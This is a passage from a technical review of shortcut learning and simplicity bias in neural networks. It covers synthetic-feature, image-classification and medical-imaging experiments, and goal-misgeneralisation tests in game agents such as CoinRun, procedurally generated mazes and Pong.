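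The digit was the better feature for these networks, since it gave them 100 per cent accuracy and the photograph gave them about 95. The experiment therefore doesn't show that networks use simple features instead of better ones, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of this. It does support an extreme version of the weak claim, because the networks ignored the photograph to a surprising degree.

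Ignoring the photograph made the networks easier to fool. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small change to the pixels that would make DenseNet-121 misclassify many images, and 99.3 per cent of the change they found was in the digit. Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem on their synthetic data, because all the networks ignored the same complex features.

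The evidence for the strong claim comes from an experiment in which networks used a feature that predicted the class 95 per cent of the time and ignored features that predicted it perfectly. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was the easy feature. Its sign gave the class in 90 per cent of examples, and in the other 10 per cent it fell in a narrow band around zero where its sign was random. The other 49 numbers were the perfect features, and the two classes occupied seven alternating bands along each of them.

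When the researchers removed the first number from the data, the same small, fully connected networks learned the harder features from the same number of examples and reached 100 per cent accuracy. The easy feature had therefore lowered their accuracy by 5 points, and a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not recover the loss.

The networks classified between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples correctly, more than they could have using the easy feature alone. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new examples. Memorising the exceptions would allow gradient starvation to continue.

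The compression account implies that enough data would reverse the result, but the amount needed may be large. A perfect rule saves one bit per example compared with guessing. The easy feature falls short of this by at most about 0.1 bits, because its value shows which 10 per cent of examples are uncertain. The shortfall would be 0.29 bits if the errors could fall on any example. A complex rule might therefore need about ten times as many examples to displace the easy feature as it needs to beat guessing. The networks could learn the complex features when trained on them alone, but this does not show that they had enough data for an ideal learner to prefer those features.

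### Measuring predictivity and availability separately

The two halves of the digit images differ in many ways. To vary predictivity and availability independently, Hermann and colleagues start with two numbers instead of a picture. The shortcut feature z_s is more available, and the core feature z_c is at least as predictive. For an example with label y, equal to +1 or −1, they draw the two numbers from normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c and a variance of 1. Within each class, the numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

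A feature's predictivity, written ρ, then depends only on μ:

ρ = ½ (1 + erf(μ/√2)),

where erf is the error function from statistics.

The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

in which w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Only the ratio of the amplifications α_s and α_c matters, and it measures the shortcut's advantage in availability. When the researchers nest a feature, they do so before adding the two parts together.

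To measure reliance, they feed the trained network 900 test points that evenly cover the possible combinations of z_s and z_c. If ŷ is 1 when the network predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise, its reliance on the shortcut is

(2/n) (|Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)|),

where n is the number of test points. A network that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that follows both equally scores 0. Shortcut bias is this score minus the score of an optimal classifier.

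The optimal classifier's score depends on the data. With a core predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.8, it gives the core feature about 11 times as much, because the shortcut is correlated with the core feature and so adds little information.

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on sets of 3,200 examples, and the results supported both the weak claim and the strong one. In one condition, where the shortcut had a ratio of 64 and a predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew as the researchers added layers to the network. Nesting had a similar effect, as networks preferred a feature near the surface to one nested several layers deep. Linear networks came much closer to the optimum, so the core feature's small size alone did not prevent a network from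 using it.

A ratio of 64 is extreme, and it is hard to say what it would mean in a photograph. The researchers next trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on pictures with smaller ratios. Each picture contained a circle and a square at random positions. The shortcut feature set the circle's colour, and the core feature set the square's. The square covered 400 of about 50,000 pixels, and the circle was between one and five times as large.

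When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, shortcut bias increased with the size of the circle. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive. This is the most direct evidence for the strong claim in images, because the two features are of the same kind and differ only in size and outline. A positive shortcut bias shows only that the network relied on the circle more than its predictivity justified, so the network may still have relied mainly on the square, although Hermann and colleagues describe it as preferring the circle.

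The network relied too much on backgrounds in the bird photographs. Similarly, when it had to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's face attractive, it relied too much on whether the person was smiling. But the optimal classifier in these comparisons has a large advantage because it is given the feature values, whereas a network has to learn what distinguishes water birds from land birds, in this case from 1,200 photographs. If the network can identify the bird only 80 per cent of the time, it is sensible to rely on a background that matches the label 90 per cent of the time. The photograph experiments therefore don't clearly meet the second condition for the strong claim.

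The experiments give good evidence that availability matters. The researchers kept the predictivities fixed and made the background less available by removing patches of it, turning it grey, blurring it or adding noise. Each change helped the networks classify more birds correctly in images where the background pointed to the wrong answer. Enlarging the bird also helped, although this made the bird more available as well as making the background less available.

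### How reliable does a texture have to be?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied predictivity over a wider range. They blended an artificial texture into small photographs from ten categories, so that each category had its own texture. The texture t matched the category y with probability p, which they call cue precision. With more than two classes, they also express predictivity as the number of bits of information that the texture gives about the label:

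I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1)),

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, a texture that is right 10 per cent of the time gives no information, one that is right 75 per cent of the time gives 1.72 bits, and a perfect one gives 3.32.

The researchers tested the trained networks on images whose object and texture belonged to different categories. They trained some of the networks from scratch on these images. In other cases, they trained only a linear classifier on a fixed representation of each image, usually taken from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. The table gives average results for each kind of training.

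| How often the texture matched in training | Trained from scratch: followed object | Trained from scratch: followed texture | Fixed features: followed object | Fixed features: followed texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 7% | 57% | 5% |
| 25% | 24% | 29% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 15% | 56% | 51% | 18% |
| 75% | 9% | 75% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 11% | 86% |

The networks trained from scratch had hardly learned to recognise the objects. The first row shows that they identified only 31 per cent of them even when the texture was useless. In practice, a texture that was right 50 or 75 per cent of the time was therefore the better feature for them. So although they relied much more on a texture that was right half of the time than on the object, which was always right, this is not clear evidence for the strong claim.

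With fixed features, object information was easier to extract, and the classifiers followed the object more often than a texture that indicated the correct label 75 per cent of the time. How available a feature is thus depends on the encoder as well as the image. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the earlier training from that of using a linear classifier, which other experiments have found to be less biased.

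Park and colleagues also found that avoiding a shortcut early in training did not give lasting protection. They took the networks that had been trained with uninformative textures and trained them further on data in which the texture was a strong cue. After one pass through the new data, the networks classified 83 per cent of conflicting images by texture, up from 7 per cent. After 48 passes, the figure was 100 per cent. Degrading the images did not help either, as long as the texture still predicted the label.

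### A failure in medical imaging

Experiments with artificial textures and coloured circles don't show whether the strong claim holds in real applications. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark et al., 2026) describes a possible case. The researchers had two kinds of image of the same slices of prostate tissue. One was the usual colour photograph of tissue stained with dye. The other was an infrared image with ten channels, which recorded how strongly the tissue absorbed light at different wavelengths and so contained more chemical information. They trained a ResNet-50 on each kind to detect tumours.

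The network trained on the richer infrared images was right 76.4 per cent of the time on new patients, compared with 83.9 per cent for the one trained on stained tissue. To find out why, the researchers removed all spatial detail from each infrared image, keeping only the average absorption at each wavelength. A network trained on these averages came within half a point of one trained on the full images. Averaging the stained-tissue images in the same way lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. The infrared networks had in effect learned to rely on the average spectrum and got little of lasting value from the structure of the tissue.

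The infrared images did contain the missing information. When the researchers used a second network to convert them into imitation stained images, a classifier trained on the converted images reached 83.2 per cent. Oh and colleagues conclude that the spectrum was easy to use and good enough for most training examples, so there was little pressure to learn about structure. As further evidence, they trained networks on one infrared channel at a time. The more useful a channel was without spatial detail, the less its network responded to fine detail.

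This comes close to the strong claim, since an easy feature seems to have kept a network from learning a better one. The second condition is again the weak point, because the infrared classifier might have failed to learn the relevant structures even without an easy spectrum to rely on. The conversion network had learned from pairs of infrared and stained images, which gave it information about which structures matter that the tumour labels alone may not provide. The accuracies also varied considerably between groups of patients, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±4 to 5 points.

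Oh and colleagues tried many general remedies, including randomly altering the colours and giving more weight to examples the network got wrong. The best reached 80.4 per cent. Part of the difficulty is that the spectrum is a legitimate sign of cancer, so suppressing it also removes useful information.

### Ordinary photographs and the trouble with scores

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* examined 10,000 features inside a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measured a feature's complexity by how much computation the network needed to extract it. Simple features dominated early in training, while complex ones appeared gradually and tended to matter less to the network's decisions. This fits a simplicity bias, but the complex features may just have been less informative.

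How much simplicity bias is best also seems to depend on the task. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* studied versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The paper measures simplicity bias as a network's sensitivity to broad, gradual changes in an image divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. The researchers could strengthen the bias by smoothing the network's activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input.

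In a version of ResNet-50, a fairly strong adjustment raised average accuracy on small photographs of everyday objects from 90.7 to 92.1 per cent. A milder adjustment worked best on more detailed wildlife photographs. The strong adjustment also made the network easier to fool, lowering its accuracy under one standard attack from 41 to 27 per cent. These experiments concern simple functions rather than the choice between two features, but they suggest that removing simplicity bias entirely would be a mistake.

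Much of the evidence about classifiers' feature preferences in ordinary photographs comes from cue-conflict tests, and recent work has made the scores from these tests look less trustworthy. Burgert and colleagues argue that texture may be too conspicuous in the standard test images because it covers the background as well as the object. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, this amplifies texture in the test image itself.

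Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 6,000 source images in 20 categories, half of which people recognise mainly by shape and half mainly by texture. They showed networks one cue at a time and recorded how highly the correct label ranked among all the labels the network could give. A shape score of 1 means the correct label always came first, and a score of 0.5 could mean it always came second. They calculated texture preference by dividing the texture score by the sum of the two scores, so a value of 0.5 is balanced. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the older images and 0.49 on the new ones.

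However, a network that recognises shape and texture equally well in isolation may still follow texture whenever the two conflict. The new score is therefore better evidence of which features a network can use, and a conflict test with balanced images is better evidence of which one it follows when they conflict.

The features a network relies on also vary with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A fixed ranking of features by ease would not predict this, so which features are informative in each field probably matters too.

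### Do networks simply follow the most predictive feature?

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) compared people with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They concluded that the network came to rely on the most predictive feature while people did not. This conclusion seems to conflict with the strong claim.

Both had to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of coloured patches arranged in segments. One clue to the category was the overall shape that the segments formed. The other clue varied between experiments and was the position of a patch of a certain colour, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. The test figures had both clues, conflicting clues, only the shape, or only the other clue.

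When shape and a second feature were both perfectly predictive, the network in *Feature blindness* favoured the second feature. The researchers then scattered the segments of 20 per cent of the training figures, which removed their shape but left the second feature perfectly predictive. The network now relied almost entirely on the second feature, even after training on images designed to encourage the use of shape, and even when the researchers froze all but the last of its 50 layers.

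People behaved very differently. With three of the four clues, they continued to use shape after it had become less reliable. Their accuracy on figures with only the other clue was between 18 and 24 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The exception was the colour of the whole figure. When both clues were perfect, 12 of 25 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. When shape was less reliable, 7 of a different group of 25 relied on it.

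The network's behaviour is consistent with the strong claim that ease can outweigh predictiveness, because that claim still allows predictiveness to have an effect. The networks of Hermann and Lampinen and of Park and colleagues also relied more on a feature as it became more predictive. An unbiased learner would switch its preference when the two features were equally predictive, so a switch at any other point indicates bias.

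Malhotra and colleagues could not have found that point, because they made the network's preferred clue more predictive, so ease and predictiveness favoured the same clue. They ran no experiment in which shape was perfectly predictive and the other clue was right only 80 per cent of the time. If the network had still followed the other clue in that experiment, and could have learned the shapes without it, the result would have supported the strong claim.

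The network's initial preference is consistent with the weak claim if the other clues were easier for it than shape, which the experiment did not measure separately. In the experiment with patch positions, the clues were also not quite equal, because a figure with a coloured patch in one place had blank spaces in the places that would have indicated other categories. Even an ideal statistical learner favoured the patch in that experiment.

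The people in the study relied on a less predictive feature and ignored a perfect one, which is how networks behave according to the strong claim. They probably couldn't learn to use most of the clues. In follow-up experiments without any useful shape, people still failed to learn from local clues, even when the researchers told them what kind of clue to look for. But many participants did learn to use the colour of the whole figure. The 7 people who relied on shape in that case could plainly see a better feature, which others learned to use from the same training.

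## Game agents trained on agreeing features and tested on conflicting ones

Unlike a classifier, an agent doesn't output an answer, so experimenters have to infer its goal from where it goes. In a cue-conflict test, they count how often it reaches the place each feature marks. Here, "prefers" means only that the agent reaches one object first more often than the other.

The counts mean little if the agent can no longer find its way. Langosco and colleagues therefore set two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Reward must be low in the new environment, and the agent's path x must be more probable under models that pursue some goal than under models that follow fixed reactions. The probability under the goal-pursuing models is

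p(x) = Σ p(x | R) η(R),

a sum over possible goals R, each weighted by its prior probability η(R). The other probability is a similar sum over fixed rules of reaction. The researchers checked the definition on scripted paths in a small grid maze. It correctly classed a path to the goal's old position as goal-directed, and the path of a policy that had lost its way as not. The calculation is impractical for larger games, where experimenters use simpler checks, such as whether the agent still gets past obstacles.

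### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player dodges monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. The coin was the only source of reward. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

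An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of them. A crude policy that just ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent was better at avoiding hazards, which may explain the difference. An agent that wants the coin doesn't score 100 per cent either. After a human had picked the coin as the correct goal, the researchers retrained an agent to pursue it, and that agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. (Their method of correction is a company's proprietary algorithm, but the result for the ordinary agent doesn't depend on it.)

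Making the coin invisible is a better control. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained ten agents with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they mostly hit it by chance. In Langosco and colleagues' version of this control, the agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had some effect.

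"Run right" and "go to the wall" would both explain the agent's behaviour. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall in 114 episodes and kept going through it every time, which fits "run right".

The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the estimate. The policy and the critic share one convolutional encoder but came to rely on different things. Ranking features by how easily an encoder can extract them would not have predicted this difference.

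CoinRun is also a less direct test of feature choice than it appears. The agent needs the image to avoid monsters, but it can run right without knowing where the goal is. It may have learned this policy easily because the action is nearly constant, not because one visual feature was easier to extract than another.

### The yellow line and the gem

In the maze experiment with the yellow line, the goal appeared in random places, so the agent could not reliably reach it by learning a single direction or position. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This figure comes from 102 episodes and excludes cases where the only way to the gem led through the line. With so few episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 82 to 94 per cent.

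Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a problem with the images the agent sees. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64, which leaves each square in the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. When visible, they occupied one to four pixels. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

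Suppose an agent had no preference, went to whichever object was visible, and chose at random if it could see both or neither. It would reach the gem in

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

of the episodes. The observed 89 per cent is well above this, so the disappearing lines don't explain the whole result. But a fair comparison would start from something like 65 per cent, not 50.

The small size of the objects also limits what the experiment can show about the weak claim. Colour and shape were equally predictive in the full-size picture, but the agent received a shrunken image, in which a line reduced to two pixels is still yellow and hard to recognise as a line. Colour was therefore probably the more reliable sign of the goal in the agent's input, and even a learner without a simplicity bias would have favoured it.

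### A smaller maze and a thousand agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the task. Their mazes are five squares by five and fill the image, so each square is about 13 pixels wide and the shapes are clearly visible. The mazes have no dead ends, so neither object can block the way to the other. The red, green and blue values of each object's colour are either 0 or 255. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of graphics processor time instead of 40 hours, so the researchers could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

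For most experiments, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured competence by how long the agents took to reach an object. A trained agent needed 4 steps on average, and one that moved at random needed 96. They used an invisible second object to measure how often an agent steps on one by accident, and on that basis treated a score of 80 per cent as a full preference.

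The original result held after these changes. Most agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. Small, disappearing objects therefore can't be the only reason agents follow colour in this task.

When the researchers then changed the line in the test to green, many agents preferred it to the gem, though others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer navigate well. A general rule that agents follow colour over shape would not predict the preference for the green line, which differs in colour from the training object just as the red line does.

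Their proposed explanation depends on how computers encode colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green channels and zero in the blue one, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both.

An agent that uses only the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. An agent that uses only the red channel can detect both objects. If it goes to the red line, it seems to prefer shape. If the test used a green line instead, the red-channel agent would detect only the gem, and the green-channel agent would detect both objects.

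If this is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. The preference between the two lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line, less than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about both colour and shape.

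The agents could have used shape even if the channel explanation is correct. In the red channel, a red line and a yellow gem are equally bright. An agent that uses only this channel can't tell them apart by colour, so if it consistently chooses the line, it is presumably responding to the line's shape or size.

Another of their experiments was closer to a pure conflict between colour and shape. They trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel contained the goal. They expected no misgeneralisation, because the agents had no choice of channel. But when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this. In other tests, agents trained on the red line seemed to avoid blue and green lines, perhaps because they treated those lines as walls. Some agents might have avoided the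 yellow line for the same reason, because it has a green component.

The background also affected the results. The game's standard textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which can make an object stand out more in one channel than in another. The tests with red and green lines gave more similar results on black backgrounds than on the standard textures. On grey backgrounds, the remaining difference disappeared, but more agents had trouble navigating.

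### What the random seed changes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) warned that the random seed can change how well an agent performs. It recommends caution even with averages over several runs, because a different set of seeds may give a different average. In the maze, the seed also changed which goal the agent pursued, even among equally competent agents. This is a direct example of underspecification, since the reward did not favor one channel over another.

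Retraining a single agent may therefore give a different result. An average over many agents can also be misleading. If 100 agents choose the red line over the green line half of the time on average, each agent might be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer red and the other half green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each line, and many had no strong preference.

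To look for rare behaviour, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so agents can detect it in more ways. They tested every agent with 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another performed worse than random movement when each line appeared in only one channel. Two more did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

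The researchers found these agents by searching a large set of results for anything unusual, so "1 in 500" is only a rough estimate of how common such outliers are. Each agent's score comes from 1,000 levels, however, so the scores are not just noise. The white gem matches the goal's colour exactly, while the yellow line matches its shape and two of its three colour channels. A strong preference for the colour match was common among agents trained on a yellow line and extremely rare among those trained on a white one, although both groups used the same network and maze.

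### Agents that follow shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained convolutional agents in 8-by-8 mazes, with each square drawn at 16 by 16 pixels. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible goals.

They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals, giving 96 more. They analyzed preferences using these 108 agents. For their predictive model, they added 190 agents whose training sometimes included a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

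The tests also included one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Brown and Young summarised the results with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object. The scores can describe an agent well only if its choices are reasonably consistent across pairs. The researchers tested this by fitting each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and using them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.7 per cent of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though their training had never required them to choose between most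 of these objects.

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the agent's scores over all objects with that feature. Agents trained on a shape usually valued that shape more than agents trained on a colour valued that colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest. But the result depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross valued crosses much more than red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly valued red objects and only weakly valued diamonds.

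Black is a special case because the maze walls are also black, which made colour a less reliable sign of the goal than shape. When an agent trained on a black cross follows shape, it is therefore using the more predictive feature. For red and blue goals without a distractor, colour and shape each identified the goal perfectly, so those agents do test the weak claim.

### Predicting preferences from training

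Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences from an agent's training history without looking inside its network. It represents the agent by a list of ten numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ marks which colour and shape the object has. S is a matrix that determines how strongly each feature affects learning and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. If two objects have values v_a and v_b, the model predicts that the agent reaches the first with probability

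e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1).

The 1 in the denominator allows for episodes in which the agent reaches neither object.

The method then simulates training by adjusting w to increase

J = p + τh(p),

where p is the probability of reaching the goal. The function h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Its weight τ keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Without a distractor, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If the agent has a second stage of training, the simulation continues from the values of w at the end of the first.

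If all values start at zero, an object φ′ that was not the goal ends up with the value

v′ = (1/τ) × (φ′ · Mφ) / (φ · Mφ),

where φ is the training goal and M = SSᵀ measures how similar the features are in their effect on learning. The diagonal entries of M give the strength of each feature. They are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the plus and for the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Most of the shapes are stronger than the colours, but red and blue are stronger than the diamond.

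The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so the training goal has a value of about 1.43. For an agent trained on a red cross, the formula gives a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red plus 0.42. In episodes where the agent reaches one of the two, it should choose the blue cross, which matches the training goal in shape, about 62 per cent of the time. With the same fitted numbers, the formula predicts that an agent trained on a red diamond will favour colour instead. A blue diamond has a value of 0.60 and a red plus 1.04, so the agent should choose the red plus in about 61 per cent of such episodes.

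The model has 57 fitted numbers, which all 298 agents share. Its average prediction error, measured by how far the predicted probabilities diverge from the observed ones, was 0.151. Guessing that all outcomes are equally likely gave an error of 0.368, and fitting a separate value to every object for every agent gave 0.092. The error rose only to 0.153 when Brown and Young tested the model on agents they left out of the fitting. The model correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice 88 per cent of the time when they included episodes that ended without a choice, and 79 per cent when they excluded those episodes.

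### How early goals persist

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the other two-stage agents. In the model, this happens because the second stage changes w only as much as needed to make the new goal valuable enough. Neither blue nor diamonds appear in that stage, so nothing penalises the agent for valuing them.

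When the two goals had a feature in common, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, after training on a red cross, an agent that had already trained on another red object valued the cross shape much less than an agent with no earlier training did. According to the formula, an agent trained on a red diamond already gives a red cross 42 per cent of the value it needs, so only 58 per cent is left to learn, and red takes up part of that. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the feature that prevents learning was itself learned in an earlier task and need not be the easier one to extract.

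The order of the stages could also matter when the goals shared a feature, but its overall effect was small. Treating both stages as simultaneous raised the model's error only from 0.151 to 0.153, while using only the last stage raised it to 0.204.

Brown and Young used only one random seed for each training history. Their averages over many agents are probably less sensitive to the seed than any single comparison. But the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond comes from one agent of each kind, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that two agents with the same training can differ considerably. The fitted strengths offer some reassurance, since they are based on all 298 agents and red's is also higher than the diamond's.

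### Why the results disagree

Agents followed colour in the original maze and usually followed shape in Brown and Young's mazes, while in the simplified maze their choice depended on the colour channel. An earlier study suggests that the other tasks an agent learns can also affect which feature it follows. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues trained agents in a simulated 3D room to go to the object that matched a word.

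Some of the words named colours and others named shapes. A few were ambiguous, such as "dax", which always accompanied a black pencil. In the test, agents were asked for a "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had learned eight shape words and eight colour words tended to choose the black fork, while agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to choose the blue pencil. Colour and shape identified the "dax" equally well during training, so the agents' choice depended on which other words they had learned.

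The table summarises the differences between the four studies.

| Study | Image size in pixels | Size of the objects | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | 64 × 64 | Often 1–4 pixels or invisible | Residual convolutional, no memory | Colour |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | 64 × 64 | Squares about 13 pixels wide | Same as above | Varies with colours and seed |
| Brown and Young | 128 × 128 | Squares 16 pixels wide | Three convolutional layers, no memory | Usually shape |
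| Hill and colleagues | 84 × 84 | Varies as the agent moves | Convolutional with memory | Varies with the words taught |

Resolution probably contributed to the original result, since shape is hard to recognise in one to four pixels. But it can't explain the whole disagreement, because most agents still followed colour when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the objects larger. The objects' appearance also matters. In Brown and Young's mazes, the cross had more than twice the strength of the diamond, so researchers who used only diamonds could have concluded that colour is stronger than shape.

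Colour coding is the best-supported cause, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the colours while keeping the network and the shapes the same. A test with a yellow gem and a red line favours the gem, which keeps both of the goal's colour channels while the line loses one. Brown and Young's red and blue share no bright channel, which might make a shape harder to recognise in a new colour, but a white maze floor could reverse this effect. Against white, red and blue objects both appear as dark shapes in the green channel, so an agent that uses that channel would recognise a cross in either colour. Brown and Young did not test this.

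The network's effect is harder to assess because none of the studies trained two networks on the same maze. The same residual network produced agents that followed colour and others that followed shape, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the preference, though a different network might still change the average. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known preference for shape in convolutional networks. Hill and colleagues also used a convolutional network, but found a preference for colour when they taught colour and shape words equally. They suggest that networks trained on photographs prefer shape because of the data, since the labels in ImageNet mostly name things that differ in shape.

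Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was easier to decode than shape in untrained networks. A prediction based on this finding would have been right for the original maze but wrong for most of Brown and Young's goals. A useful prediction would require measuring decodability on images from the game itself.

### When the easier feature sometimes fails

In the experiments with a fixed coin, the yellow line, the red and blue goals without distractors, and the word "dax", the two features agreed perfectly in training, so these experiments can test only the weak claim.

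Langosco and colleagues came closer to showing that a policy can use an easier feature instead of a more predictive one. They trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in another maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location until the region was quite large.

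They found this surprising because the corner no longer perfectly predicted the cheese's location. However, an agent could learn to go to the corner region and then look for cheese there. This rule would find the cheese in every training level and fail only when the cheese was outside that region. The result fits the weak claim, because the agent could combine location with the sight of the cheese with little or no loss of reward.

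CoinRun agents needed less variety in training than maze agents. Shah, Varma and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20 per cent of each training level, and the agents then collected it wherever it appeared. The layout of the games may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent passes through most of the level as it runs right, so a rule such as "run right and take the coin when it appears" works almost everywhere. A maze agent that heads for a corner, however, may never come near the cheese.

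The best evidence for the strong claim in these games comes from varying how often the two goals disagree. In the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained with the cheese elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels still went to the corner, although the cheese was strictly the better guide. They could have learned to follow the cheese, since agents trained only on levels with the cheese elsewhere did so. The researchers also tested individual agents with the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze. Agents that had trained on more levels with the cheese away from the corner reached it in a larger share of positions, so the shift between goals was gradual.

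This only narrowly meets the definition of the strong claim, because the lost reward is small enough for imperfect training to hide. None of the experiments on colour and shape gave agents features that differed as much in reliability as those in Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings. Such a test would be easy to set up in Brown and Young's mazes. If the goal were a red cross and 20 per cent of the levels also contained a red diamond that gave no reward, colour would sometimes lead the agent to the wrong object, while shape never would.

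## Changing a game after the agent has learned it

The maze experiments tested colour against shape because the researchers already suspected that agents would choose between them. Another approach is to change one thing in a game that an agent has mastered and see whether it still plays well. This can reveal that the agent relies on a feature nobody had thought to test. The clearest example comes from Pong.

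### The opponent's paddle

In the Atari version of Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down the right-hand side of the screen to return a ball, and the computer controls a paddle on the left. The first side to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The computer's paddle follows the height of the ball with a small delay, so an agent could position its own paddle by following either the ball or the computer's paddle.

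Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents playing Pong copy the opponent. They noticed this because they had built agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. Fixed formulas use the list to compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a small network chooses an action from these numbers. After training, the researchers converted the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In the Pong example they examined, the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

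To measure how closely the paddle follows the ball, the heights of both were recorded every ten frames while an agent played at random for 100,000 frames. The Pearson correlation was 0.996, and the rank correlations were 0.995 (Spearman) and 0.964 (Kendall).

They then made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing. In the ordinary game, SCoBots had averaged 17.2 and agents that learned from pixels 16.4. With the paddle hidden, both kinds of agent did about as badly as random play, which scores −20.7 in the ordinary game.

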